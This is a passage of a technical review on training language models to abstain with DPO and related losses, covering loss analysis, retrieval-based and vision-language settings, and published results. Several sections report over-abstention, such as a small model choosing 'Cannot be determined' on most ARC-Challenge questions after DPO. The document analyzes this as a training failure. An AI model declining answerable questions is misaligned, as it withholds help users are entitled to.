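$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x), \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

The second part is fixed, so the mixture can't fall to zero, and the loss can't keep falling just because the wrong answer keeps getting less likely. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the good outcome in the example (10% and 15%) has a loss of 0.60. The bad outcome (1% and 1.5%) has a loss of 0.70, slightly above the starting value of 0.69.

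The method also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. This guarantee is weak for an abstention that starts at 2%, which could still fall to 1%. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, Bounded-DPO scored 74.28 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 72.73 for DPO. These are single runs, and none tested abstention. Bounded-DPO would probably help a model that fails to learn to abstain, but it has no mechanism to stop abstention from spreading to other questions.

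### When the reference model rarely abstains

A model can also stop learning from an abstention pair too early. DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so if the reference almost never says "I don't know", even a small increase in the probability of saying it can count as a large improvement.

$\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in the model being trained, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference in the reference model. The factor $g$ is $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. It drops below 0.5 as soon as $\Delta_\theta$ exceeds $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, even if the model being trained still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

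In their example, $\beta$ is 1, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −3 and $\Delta_\theta$ has reached −1. For an abstention pair, this means the wrong answer was about 20 times as likely as "I don't know" at first and is still 2.7 times as likely. But $g$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.119, so the pair has lost about three quarters of its weight in the gradient before the model has learned to prefer abstaining.

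At the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used, the same figures give a $g$ of 0.45, and the problem almost disappears. It returns if the abstention is a long sentence that the model is very unlikely to write. Suppose the reference model gives that sentence a log-probability 35 lower than the wrong answer's. When training has narrowed the gap by 30, $g$ has fallen to 0.047, but the wrong answer is still about 150 times as likely as the abstention.

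Applying Yuan and colleagues' analysis to abstention is an inference, because they didn't study it. In UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, about 45% of pairs had a negative $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ even with a reference model that preference training had already improved. The share should be much higher among pairs in which an abstention is preferred to a wrong answer the model often gives, unless the model has first learned to abstain.

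One proposal is to replace $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. The pair then continues to influence training strongly until the model itself prefers the chosen response. In a matched comparison on UltraFeedback, this raised the share of test pairs the model ordered correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%.

The change could easily do harm in abstention training. Yuan and colleagues warn that it may amplify bad labels, because the reference model's preference is sometimes correct when the label is wrong. Cheng and colleagues' strictest threshold labels a question as unknown even if the model answers it correctly nine times out of ten. The reference model strongly favors answering such a question, usually correctly, and standard DPO limits the damage because its pull toward abstaining weakens. The change would remove that limit and push the model harder to abstain on a question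 it can nearly always answer.

### One sentence, thousands of pairs

The abstention sentence can be the chosen response in half the dataset, while a wrong answer such as "Ottavio Bottecchia" may appear in only one pair. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, each pair that favors abstention makes that sentence a little more likely after questions in general.

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose training can change only one thing, the implied reward for abstaining minus the implied reward for answering, and has to change it by the same amount $d$ on every question. If $n_a$ pairs prefer the abstention to a wrong answer and $n_c$ pairs prefer a correct answer to the abstention, the total loss is

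$$-n_a\log\sigma(d) - n_c\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d = \ln(n_a/n_c)$. With equal numbers of the two kinds, $d$ is zero and the model's overall tendency to abstain doesn't change. With no correct-over-abstention pairs, there is no minimum. The loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, and the best policy is to abstain on everything.

DPO turns $d$ into a change in the odds of abstaining, multiplying them by $(n_a/n_c)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an imbalance of 55 to 45 multiplies the odds on every question by about 7, and an imbalance of 2 to 1 multiplies them by 1,024. Training rarely runs long enough to change the odds this much, and a real model can also learn which questions deserve an abstention. But abstaining more on every question is an easy way to reduce the loss early in training, and only pairs that reject the abstention counteract this.

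Those opposing pairs may have less effect than we would expect from their number. If the model's internal vectors all had the same length and direction, Razin and colleagues' score would be positive whenever the rejected response had more tokens than the chosen one. A pair that prefers a correct one-word answer to a full-sentence abstention meets this condition, so training on it might lower the correct answer's probability. This is only a reading of the formula, and an experiment would be needed to confirm it.

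### A model that chose "Cannot be determined"

The clearest case of over-abstention after preference training comes from *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026), a study of small models and social bias. Rath trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions from the bias benchmark BBQ. Each question asks which of two people a description fits. Half of the questions include the information needed to decide, and the rest leave it out, so the correct answer to those is "unknown".

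Rath made 2,774 preference pairs from matched versions of these questions. The preferred response was the letter of the "unknown" option when the text didn't settle the answer, and the letter of the correct person when it did. Rath trained the model with DPO for one pass, with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Although most of the study concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, this run started from a version of SmolLM2 fine-tuned on human-written answers.

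Rath then added a "Cannot be determined" option, which is never correct, to three ordinary benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and CommonsenseQA. The last column shows how much lower the DPO model's accuracy was with the option than without it.

| Benchmark | Original model chose it | Fine-tuned model chose it | DPO model chose it | DPO model's accuracy loss |
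|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 7.1% | 6.0% | 86.5% | 49 points |
| MMLU | 13.0% | 8.6% | 67.8% | 33 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.1% | 30 points |

Rath sampled answers with a single random seed and trained most of the modified models only once. Each benchmark has more than 1,100 questions, so gaps this large can't be due to sampling noise, but another training run might give quite different percentages.

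The DPO model also did badly on BBQ. It chose "unknown" on 99.8% of the questions where that was the right answer. But when the text gave an answer that went against the stereotype, the model named a person only 34.2% of the time, down from 95.2% before DPO. Its risk on those questions fell only slightly, from about 40% to 37%. So DPO made the model answer far less often but barely improved its choice of when to answer.

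Half of the pairs favoured a definite answer. Whether that should have prevented the collapse depends on which letter each pair rejected, which Rath does not report. If the pairs with a definite answer rejected the other person's letter, none of them opposed abstention, and the simplified calculation predicts the collapse. If they rejected "unknown", the pairs were properly balanced and the model still collapsed. One plausible reason is that the model was close to guessing between the two people, so "unknown" was much easier to learn than the correct letter.

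Offering the option to abstain may itself cause part of the problem. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the "Unknown" option from questions on which models had chosen it, and the models then answered about 66% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses, they knew about a third of the answers. Rath found a similar bias in the smaller, 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, which chose "Cannot be determined" on 93.4% of ARC-Challenge questions before any further training. The 1.7-billion-parameter version had no such bias, so the prompt alone can't explain its 86.5% abstention rate.

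We shouldn't expect the same percentages from a model that writes its answers freely. BBQ tests whether a model can tell if a text contains the answer, not whether it remembers a fact, and choosing abstention from a list is easier than writing it unprompted. Cheng and colleagues' DPO model, trained on pairs that compared its own written answers with the abstention sentence, abstained less than their supervised model.

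### Remedies and their evidence

A supervised warm-up, which Cheng and colleagues used before DPO, makes the model more likely to produce the abstention sentence. That raises $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and reduces the risk of premature satisfaction. But all their DPO results start from a warmed-up model, so they don't show how much the warm-up contributed. A warm-up can also cause over-abstention by itself, which DPO then has to undo. The original SmolLM2 chose "Cannot be determined" on 14.0% of questions in ARC-Easy, a simpler science test. When Rath mixed examples of choosing "unknown" into supervised training, that share rose to 63.0% when they made up 1% of the data and 95.4% when they made up 7%.

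#### Adding a supervised loss term

A supervised term in the DPO loss directly raises the log-probability of the chosen response. It pushes with a constant strength $\alpha$, in addition to DPO's own push of $\beta g$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's push starts at 0.05, so an $\alpha$ of 1 is 20 times as strong, and the imbalance grows as $g$ shrinks. In Cho and colleagues' Qwen run, that setting drove the probability of the chosen responses toward 100% and moved the model far from its reference.

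An $\alpha$ of 0.01 was enough to help Cheng and colleagues' model produce the abstention sentence properly, although the loss maps suggest that this value is too small to matter. The experiment is stronger evidence, because the maps cover only one invented pair with starting probabilities of 40% and 10%. But the supervised term is a poor way to reduce over-abstention, because it also raises the probability of the abstention sentence in every pair that prefers it. In Razin and colleagues' work on safety refusals, removing pairs with similar responses prevented the loss of refusals better than adding a supervised term did.

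#### Balancing the pairs

Training pairs that rank a correct answer above abstention have the strongest theoretical case, since without them the loss rewards abstaining on everything. The evidence for them is mixed. Cheng and colleagues combined them with pairs that rank abstention above a wrong answer and avoided a collapse into constant abstention, while Rath's half-and-half data didn't prevent one. Balancing the pairs also shifts the break-even confidence, above which the model does better to answer, so it can make a model that is usually right more cautious.

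Two of Rath's other remedies kept the model from overusing the added option. One mixed the original model's own answers into supervised training, and the other penalised drift from the original model on selected prompts. With either remedy, SmolLM2 chose "Cannot be determined" on less than 5% of ARC-Challenge questions. But with the drift penalty, the model barely learned to abstain at all. It chose "unknown" on only 3 to 5% of the BBQ questions where that was right, about the same as before training.

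#### Letting the model word its own abstentions

Varying the form of the abstention worked better. Rath presented some supervised examples as letters, some as free text and some with the options shuffled. When this mixture made up 5% of the training data, the model chose "Cannot be determined" on 4.9% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 38.7% when letter-only examples made up 0.5%. The mixed-format model also abstained on more of the undecidable BBQ questions, 27.7% compared with 15.0% for the fine-tuned model, but its accuracy on the decidable ones fell by about 5 points. The mixed-format results come from one training run, which used supervised tuning instead of DPO.

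A model can supply such variety itself if prompted to decline in its own words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two ways of building DPO pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The chosen responses were refusals written either by people or by the model itself, following a system prompt. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned low probability to their wording. Training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities, while training on its own refusals had neither effect.

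Li and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and it concerns safety refusals, but the mechanism should also apply to abstention. A sentence in the model's own style starts out more probable, so training doesn't have to raise its probability as much, and the increase is spread over several wordings instead of going to one fixed sentence. Liang and colleagues built their abstentions this way but did not report how often the trained models abstained.

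Abstentions are harder to count when the model words them freely. If a grader mistakes them for wrong answers, a developer could conclude that the model abstains too little and train it to abstain more.

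## How are pairs built when the model is given documents?

The pair rules so far label a question by what the model can answer from memory. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Whether the model should abstain then depends on both the retrieved passages and the model's memory.

The answer may be in the model, in the passages, in both or in neither. Some researchers count a question as answerable if either source has the answer, and others only if the passages do. The two rules differ on what the model should do when it knows an answer that the passages don't contain.

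### Sorting questions into four quadrants

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) accepts an answer from either the model's own knowledge or the retrieved passages. It starts with three models that had already been through retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, which trains a model on a mixture of useful and useless passages so that it learns to cope with bad search results. Two of the three never abstained, even when neither source had the answer.

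Sun and colleagues sort each question with two tests. They count the model as knowing the answer only if all ten responses sampled without passages contain the reference answer, the same rule that Cheng and colleagues used. They then ask GPT-4o whether the three retrieved passages contain or directly imply the answer. In a check of 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a program that searches for the answer's text.

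The table applies their rules to the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", using invented model mistakes. Suppose the useful passage says that Ferdinand de Lesseps won the concession in 1854 and that the canal opened in 1869, while the useless one describes the Suez Crisis of 1956.

| Where the answer is | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | "1869" | Abstention |
| Model only | "1869" | "1956", taken from the useless passage; abstention |
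| Passages only | "1869" | "1854", misread from the useful passage; "1859", from memory; abstention |
| Neither | Abstention | "1859", from memory; "1956", taken from the useless passage; "1869" |

The last row departs from the three-level order by ranking the abstention above even the correct answer. Sun and colleagues argue that rewarding a correct answer without supporting evidence may encourage guessing. That makes sense if the model could only guess the date, but "neither" also covers questions that the model gets right nine times out of ten. On those questions, the pair lowers the probability of a correct answer that the model would usually have given.

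For questions without a useful passage, the break-even confidence is therefore about 93%, as it is under Cheng and colleagues' strictest threshold. Every "neither" question produces a pair, because the reference answer can always be used as the rejected response.

### Training on the four quadrants

The training objective adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} = -\log p_\theta(k\mid q)$$

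The supervised term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same as Cheng and colleagues', but summed over the response's tokens instead of averaged. The classification term trains a small extra layer to predict which quadrant $k$ the question $q$ belongs to. Sun and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, which makes their supervised term much stronger than Cheng and colleagues'. They call their DPO loss standard, but their printed formula omits the reference model.

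They tested on 3,000 questions drawn from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The overall score counts correct answers in the first three quadrants and abstentions in the fourth. About 34% of the questions fall in the fourth, so a model that always abstained would score about 34%.

The table shows results for a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B called RAAT. We calculated every column from the published rates, except the overall score. A correct answer to a question in the "neither" quadrant counts as wrong in these figures.

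| Method | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT alone | 46.2% | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Token-probability cutoff | 38.7% | 37.9% | 76.6% | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| Supervised tuning | 24.6% | 11.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 52.2% |
| Supervised tuning, with examples in the prompt | 41.5% | 29.9% | 71.4% | 41.9% | 59.7% |
| Divide-Then-Align | 41.9% | 22.1% | 64.0% | 34.5% | 64.1% |

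Divide-Then-Align reduced correct answers by about 4 percentage points and wrong answers by almost 32. It gave as many correct answers as supervised tuning with examples in the prompt, and fewer wrong ones. Whether it is better than plain supervised tuning again depends on how harmful wrong answers are, because it answered 28 percentage points more of the test set and about two fifths of those additional answers were wrong.

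The method also raised the overall scores of two other fine-tuned models, Llama-2-13B from 51.6% to 64.8% and Llama-3-8B from 46.1% to 65.5%. Each result comes from a single training run.

The model abstained too much on questions unlike its training data. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages, and RAAT got 44.3% of the answerable ones right. That fell to 30.4% after Divide-Then-Align training on the other three datasets, but training on HotpotQA itself raised it to 52.0%.

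### What each part of the method contributes

Sun and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. "Answerable" in the next table means that at least one source has the answer.

| Change | Overall score | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained when neither source had the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| No DPO loss | 52.4% | 38.8% | 78.6% |
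| No supervised term | 37.1% | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| No classification term | 63.1% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| No "neither" questions | 48.2% | 73.3% | 0% |
| No wrong answers among the rejected responses | 58.2% | 68.5% | 38.5% |
| Labels from the passages alone | 58.9% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Labels from memory alone | 45.8% | 32.6% | 71.1% |

The supervised term teaches the model to abstain, and DPO restores answers that supervised tuning suppresses. Cheng and colleagues found the same two effects without documents. The classification term adds only a point to the score, which is too little to distinguish from variation between runs.

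When Sun and colleagues stopped rejecting wrong answers, the pairs for "neither" questions rejected only the reference answer, and the model abstained on far fewer of those questions. They did not try the opposite change, rejecting wrong answers but not the reference answer, so it's unclear whether their departure from the three-level order helps at all.

Labels from memory alone did worst. They taught the model to abstain whenever it didn't already know the answer, even when the passages contained it. The model then got only 23.1% of "passages only" questions right, compared with 52.8% for the full method. Labels from the passages alone instead lowered accuracy on "model only" questions from 68.9% to 43.4%.

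The proportion of "neither" questions in the training data also needs tuning. Raising it from 10% to 70% improved the balance between abstaining when appropriate and abstaining needlessly, but higher proportions made the model abstain too often. Training on 5,000 preference samples also worked better than training on 10,000.

### Trust-Align labels questions by the documents alone

For some uses, an answer without a source is a failure even if it's true. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this case, Trust-Align. It labels a question answerable only if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, regardless of what the model knows.

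They built about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents, including unanswerable ones whose documents resembled useful ones but didn't support the answer. They then had a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B respond to each one and found errors in about 40,000 responses. These included 13,067 answers to unanswerable questions and 8,786 abstentions on answerable ones. The rest had inaccurate claims, citations that didn't support the text, or unnecessary citations, and some responses had several faults.

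The worst half of these responses became the rejected responses in about 19,000 DPO pairs. If the question was unanswerable, the chosen response was the abstention; if it was answerable, the chosen response was a cited answer that GPT-4 assembled from the reference claims. The pairs therefore train the model against both unwarranted answers and unwarranted abstentions, using mistakes that a model actually made.

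The results date from September 2024 and cover models of up to 8 billion parameters. On three question-answering benchmarks, a Llama-3-8B model trained with FRONT, an earlier method for improving citations, answered at least 99% of questions. Trust-Align brought this much closer to the share that the documents could answer:

| Benchmark | Answerable from the documents | Answered by the FRONT model | Answered by the Trust-Align model |
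|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 22% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 100% | 16% |

A model could match these shares and still answer the wrong questions, so Song and colleagues also scored its decisions to answer or abstain. Their score is the average of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining, each of which combines precision and recall. On ASQA, the score was 41.6 with FRONT and 65.5 with Trust-Align. When they trained without any unanswerable questions, the model answered everything and the score was 39.2.

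Preference training helped less with abstention than these comparisons suggest. Supervised tuning alone scored 66.1 on the same test, slightly above Trust-Align. Across nine models and three benchmarks, DPO improved decisions about when to answer in 17 of 27 comparisons, but it improved citations more consistently.

### A small legal model that abstained too readily

In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) gave questions about Australian law to Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough for a law firm to run on its own computers. They asked each question twice, once with the correct context and once with text from an unrelated document. They told the model in the prompt to reply "Given context is not sufficient to answer" if it couldn't answer from the text.

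With this instruction, the model abstained on 87.3% of questions with the wrong context, but also on 53.2% with the correct one. When Maniyar and colleagues removed the instruction, the model almost always answered from the correct context, so it could read the text. With the wrong context, it apparently still declined in its own words 79% of the time and made up or assumed an answer the rest of the time. If those replies count as abstentions, removing one sentence from the prompt already fixed most of the problem.

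For DPO, Maniyar and colleagues made two pairs from each of 1,918 questions, both with the same reference answer and abstention. The answer is preferred when the context is correct, and the abstention is preferred when the context is wrong. Each response is preferred equally often, so the model has to use the context to tell which is better.

| Context | Abstained when prompted | Abstained after DPO |
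|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Wrong | 87.3% | 99.3% |

The test used 150 questions, each asked with both contexts. The percentages for correct contexts don't match whole numbers out of 150, so they may come from a different number of questions. With the correct context, the model's answers also became closer in meaning to the reference answers, as measured by average BERTScore, which rose from 0.853 to 0.907.

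These abstention rates are probably much better than a working system would achieve. A random legal document is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but the wrong documents a search engine returns tend to be about the right subject. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested four larger models without training them to abstain. The models abstained 95.0% of the time when given random passages, but only 74.0% of the time when a keyword search had picked similar passages that lacked the answer.

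### Ranking legal answers by evidence

Franzone and colleagues built their pairs from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of passages, three with the supporting passage and three without it. Four models answered each question with each set of passages, which gave 2,400 responses. The researchers then compared every pair of responses to the same question and passages, for a total of 3,600 comparisons.

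Another language model labelled the responses, and a fixed rule chose the winner:

- If the supporting passage is present, an attempted answer beats an abstention. Between two attempts, the one more faithful to the passages wins, then the correct one, then the more complete one.
- If the supporting passage is absent, an abstention beats any attempt, and the rule compares nothing else.

The rule discards ties, leaving 1,220 pairs. An answer beats an abstention in 610 of them, and an abstention beats an answer in 347. Faithfulness decided 169 of the rest, correctness 56 and completeness 38.

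This rule can reverse the bottom two levels of the three-level order. When the passages contain the answer, a wrong answer beats "I don't know", because the rule checks for abstention before correctness. A reward model trained on such pairs learns that answering is always better than abstaining when the evidence is there, even though a wrong reading of a criminal statute could do more harm than no reading.

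Franzone and colleagues used DPO to train Ministral-8B, an open model from Mistral, on these legal pairs and 1,600 general ones. To rank two responses, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each. The general test was ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark for ranking responses to questions that come with documents.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench (373 pairs) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
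| Rewritten legal test (156 pairs) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

The lower score is better evidence about abstention. ContextualJudgeBench includes both pairs in which the abstention should be preferred and pairs in which it should be rejected. DPO raised accuracy from 30% to 78% where the abstention should be preferred and from 74% to 93% where it should be rejected, so the model didn't simply learn to favour abstentions. Each of these figures is based on only about 50 pairs.

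The 91.7% result on the legal test is weaker evidence about abstention than it appears. In the original pairs, abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and answers about 100, so a model could choose between them by length. To remove this clue, Franzone and colleagues had the untrained Ministral-8B write longer abstentions for the pairs where abstaining is preferred. But in the pairs where answering is preferred, they replaced the short abstention with an invented answer. This affects 91 of the 156 test pairs, which no longer measure whether the model abstains too readily.

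Because of the same replacements in the training data, no legal pair has an abstention as its rejected answer any more, so only the general pairs train the model not to abstain on everything. The legal test is also very small, since its 156 pairs come from about ten questions. With the development questions included, the score was about 85%.

#### A correct ranking is not a correct answer

Both tests measure how the model ranks two supplied responses. A model that gives an abstention a probability of one in a million and an invented answer one in a billion ranks them correctly, but when it writes its own response, it will almost certainly produce something else, perhaps another invented answer. Franzone and colleagues did not test what their trained models write.

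This also biases the comparison with supervised tuning in DPO's favor, because the tests measure the gap between two responses and only DPO trains on that gap. The ranking scores might therefore understate how well the supervised model writes responses.

### When the model knows what the documents don't say

Suppose the search returns only the passage about the Suez Crisis, and the model reliably knows that the canal opened in 1869. The four pair rules give different rankings:

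| Pair rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | "1869" beats the abstention |
| Song and colleagues | The abstention beats an answer |
| Maniyar and colleagues | The abstention beats "1869" |
| Franzone and colleagues | The abstention beats any attempted answer |

Song and colleagues acknowledge that many applications expect a model to use its own knowledge, and they limit their method to applications in which every claim must come from the documents. This requirement is reasonable for a lawyer who needs to cite a source, or for a company whose policies have changed since the model was trained. A person asking a general question would usually rather get an answer the model already knows, such as "1869", than be told "I don't know" because the documents don't contain it.

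A model trained to answer only from documents can do badly when answers from its own knowledge also count. *DeclineCraft*, a benchmark published in October 2026, accepts both kinds of answer. On its questions, Trust-Align lowered the share of correct answers from 49.1% to 22.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of the loss came from abstaining on questions that other models answered correctly, because Trust-Align had trained the models to abstain if the documents didn't state the answer.

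Methods differ on what the model should do when a document is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the correct answer in a useful passage with a plausible wrong one and labels the question "abstain". Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a model that knows the true answer should give it and ignore the passage. Their method raised the overall score on ConFiQA, a set of questions with deliberately false passages, from 43.5% to 81.2%. They had trained on 4,500 examples from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle false passages from other sources.

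The "model only" case is likely to become more common as models learn more facts. In Sun and colleagues' TriviaQA test set, it covered 10% of questions for Llama-2-7B and 18% for Llama-2-13B, even though they counted a question as known only if the model got it right ten times out of ten. A model could also give the date and say it comes from memory rather than the documents, but none of the four pair rules ranks such a response separately.

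## Does the ranking work for images and tools?

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, can go wrong in more ways than a model that only reads text. The picture may not show what the question asks about, the model may misread the picture, or the model may recognise the subject without knowing the fact asked for. An agent, a model that can call outside programs such as a weather service, can also call a tool that doesn't exist and make up the result. The three-level ranking still makes sense in these cases, but researchers have to decide again what counts as a wrong answer and when the model should abstain.

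Vision-language models still rarely abstain on their own. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eight open models and three closed ones on questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying photo. The open models abstained 11.4% of the time on average and the closed ones 16.3%. When asked directly whether the photo contained enough evidence, the open models correctly said no for 78.0% of these questions and the closed ones for 94.9%. But they also said no for about 23% and 32% of the answerable questions, respectively, so part of the improvement came from a general tendency to say no.

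### Pairs for facts about pictures

In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted Cheng and colleagues' procedure to pictures. They took questions from InfoSeek, which asks for encyclopedic facts about the things in a photo. To try to ensure that any remaining failures came from missing knowledge, they used a stronger vision-language model to remove questions with an unclear picture, an imprecise answer or an answer that could be read off the picture. The filter can't guarantee this, because a picture that is clear to the stronger model may still confuse LLaVA-1.5, the older open model they trained.

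They sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known if at least 70% of the answers were correct. Under the assumptions used earlier for Cheng and colleagues' thresholds, this gives a break-even confidence of about 64%. They built the pairs by Cheng and colleagues' two rules, but for unknown questions they always used the model's most confident wrong answer as the rejected response.

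The dataset has 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, about 60% of them known. After supervised tuning, Song, Hu and colleagues compared three preference losses. DPO used the supervised model as its reference. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) need no reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda\,\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{1-\pi_\theta(y)}$$

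where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term, and the probabilities depend on both the picture and the question.

The table shows the share of all test questions with each outcome. In the "plain" test, the model received only the picture and the question. In the "prompted" test, the prompt also included two worked examples and an instruction to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. The truthful rate is the same measure Cheng and colleagues used, so always abstaining would score 40%.

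| Model and method | Plain: correct | Plain: abstained on unknown | Plain: truthful | Prompted: correct | Prompted: abstained on unknown | Prompted: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% | 45.5% | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| 7B, supervised | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| 7B, DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 63.1% |
| 7B, CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3% | 42.8% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
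| 7B, ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 26.5% | 66.5% |
| 13B, untrained | 49.9% | 4.3% | 54.2% | 49.6% | 19.8% | 69.4% |
| 13B, supervised | 34.4% | 39.1% | 73.5% | 27.5% | 39.8% | 67.3% |
| 13B, DPO | 50.2% | 6.7% | 56.9% | 49.7% | 21.4% | 71.1% |
| 13B, CPO | 44.9% | 19.0% | 63.9% | 43.7% | 30.3% | 74.0% |
| 13B, ORPO | 45.8% | 20.4% | 66.2% | 42.7% | 33.9% | 76.6% |

The paper's headline result is that the truthful rate rose from 57.9% for the untrained 7B model to 67.3% for the CPO version, with both models prompted. In the plain test, supervised tuning had the highest truthful rate at both sizes, about 7 points above ORPO, but the supervised models lost 11 to 16 points of correct answers. ORPO kept the 7B model's correct answers at their original level while raising its abstentions on unknown questions from 1.8% to 14.1% of the test set.

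The case for preference training is stronger in the prompted test. On the 13B model, ORPO scored 15.2 points higher than supervised tuning on correct answers and only 5.9 points lower on abstentions for unknown questions. Its truthful rate was also 7.2 points above the untrained model's.

DPO undid most of what supervised tuning had taught the 7B model, cutting the share of unknown questions it abstained on in the plain test from about four fifths to about a seventh. The balance of the preference pairs may explain this. If the training questions have the same 60 to 40 split, about 12,000 pairs reject the abstention and 8,000 prefer it. In the simplified calculation used earlier to explain over-abstention, that imbalance divides the odds of abstaining on every question by about 58 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. ORPO's supervised term, like the one that Cheng and colleagues added to DPO, counteracts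 some of this pressure against abstaining.

Song, Hu and colleagues define over-abstention but don't report its rate. The remaining questions in each row include both over-abstentions and wrong answers, so coverage and risk can't be calculated. The fall in correct answers is indirect evidence that supervised tuning causes more over-abstention than the preference losses do. In one example of over-abstention, the untrained model correctly placed a scene in Norway, the supervised model declined to answer, and the preference-trained models answered correctly.

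#### Science questions, blurred photos and medical scans

The models' behaviour transferred to ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, without further training. With prompting, ORPO raised the 7B model's truthful rate from 56.1% to 63.8%. It abstained on unknown questions about as often as the supervised model (35.7% against 35.5% of all questions) and gave more correct answers (28.1% against 24.0%). This is better evidence for preference training than the InfoSeek results, where ORPO always gave more correct answers but abstained less often.

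Two further tests are less informative because they measure only how often the model abstains, so a model that always abstained would get 100%. On unanswerable photos from VizWiz, many of them blurred or obscured, the supervised model abstained 95.6% of the time and the DPO model 82.8%, slightly less than the untrained model. On PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, CPO scored highest, with 93.9%. But the PMC-VQA questions do have answers, and a correct answer would count as a failure.

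Song, Hu and colleagues also measured the probability of the words "I don't know" before and after ORPO training. The average log-probability per token rose from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. They argue that this proves the model has learned its own limits. But the gap between the two kinds of question widened only from 0.08 to 0.13, and the rise on known questions was 0.12, compared with 0.17 on unknown ones. Their second measure, perplexity, adds no evidence because it is calculated directly from the average log-probability.

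### An earlier rule that weighted pairs by confidence

Wang, Zhu and colleagues had already trained LLaVA-1.5 on abstention pairs in *Drawing the Line* (2024). They used sampled accuracy as the model's confidence $c$ and set thresholds at 0.8 and 0.2 to separate known, mixed and unknown questions. Known and unknown questions produce the same pairs as under Cheng and colleagues' rules. Each mixed question produces one pair that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one and another that ranks an abstention above a wrong answer.

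Their method, confidence-aware DPO, weights the two mixed pairs by confidence:

$$\mathcal{L} = c\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{correct} \succ \text{wrong}) + (1-c)\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{abstention} \succ \text{wrong})$$

If the model got a question right 70% of the time, the pair that favours the correct answer has a weight of 0.7 and the pair that favours the abstention has 0.3.

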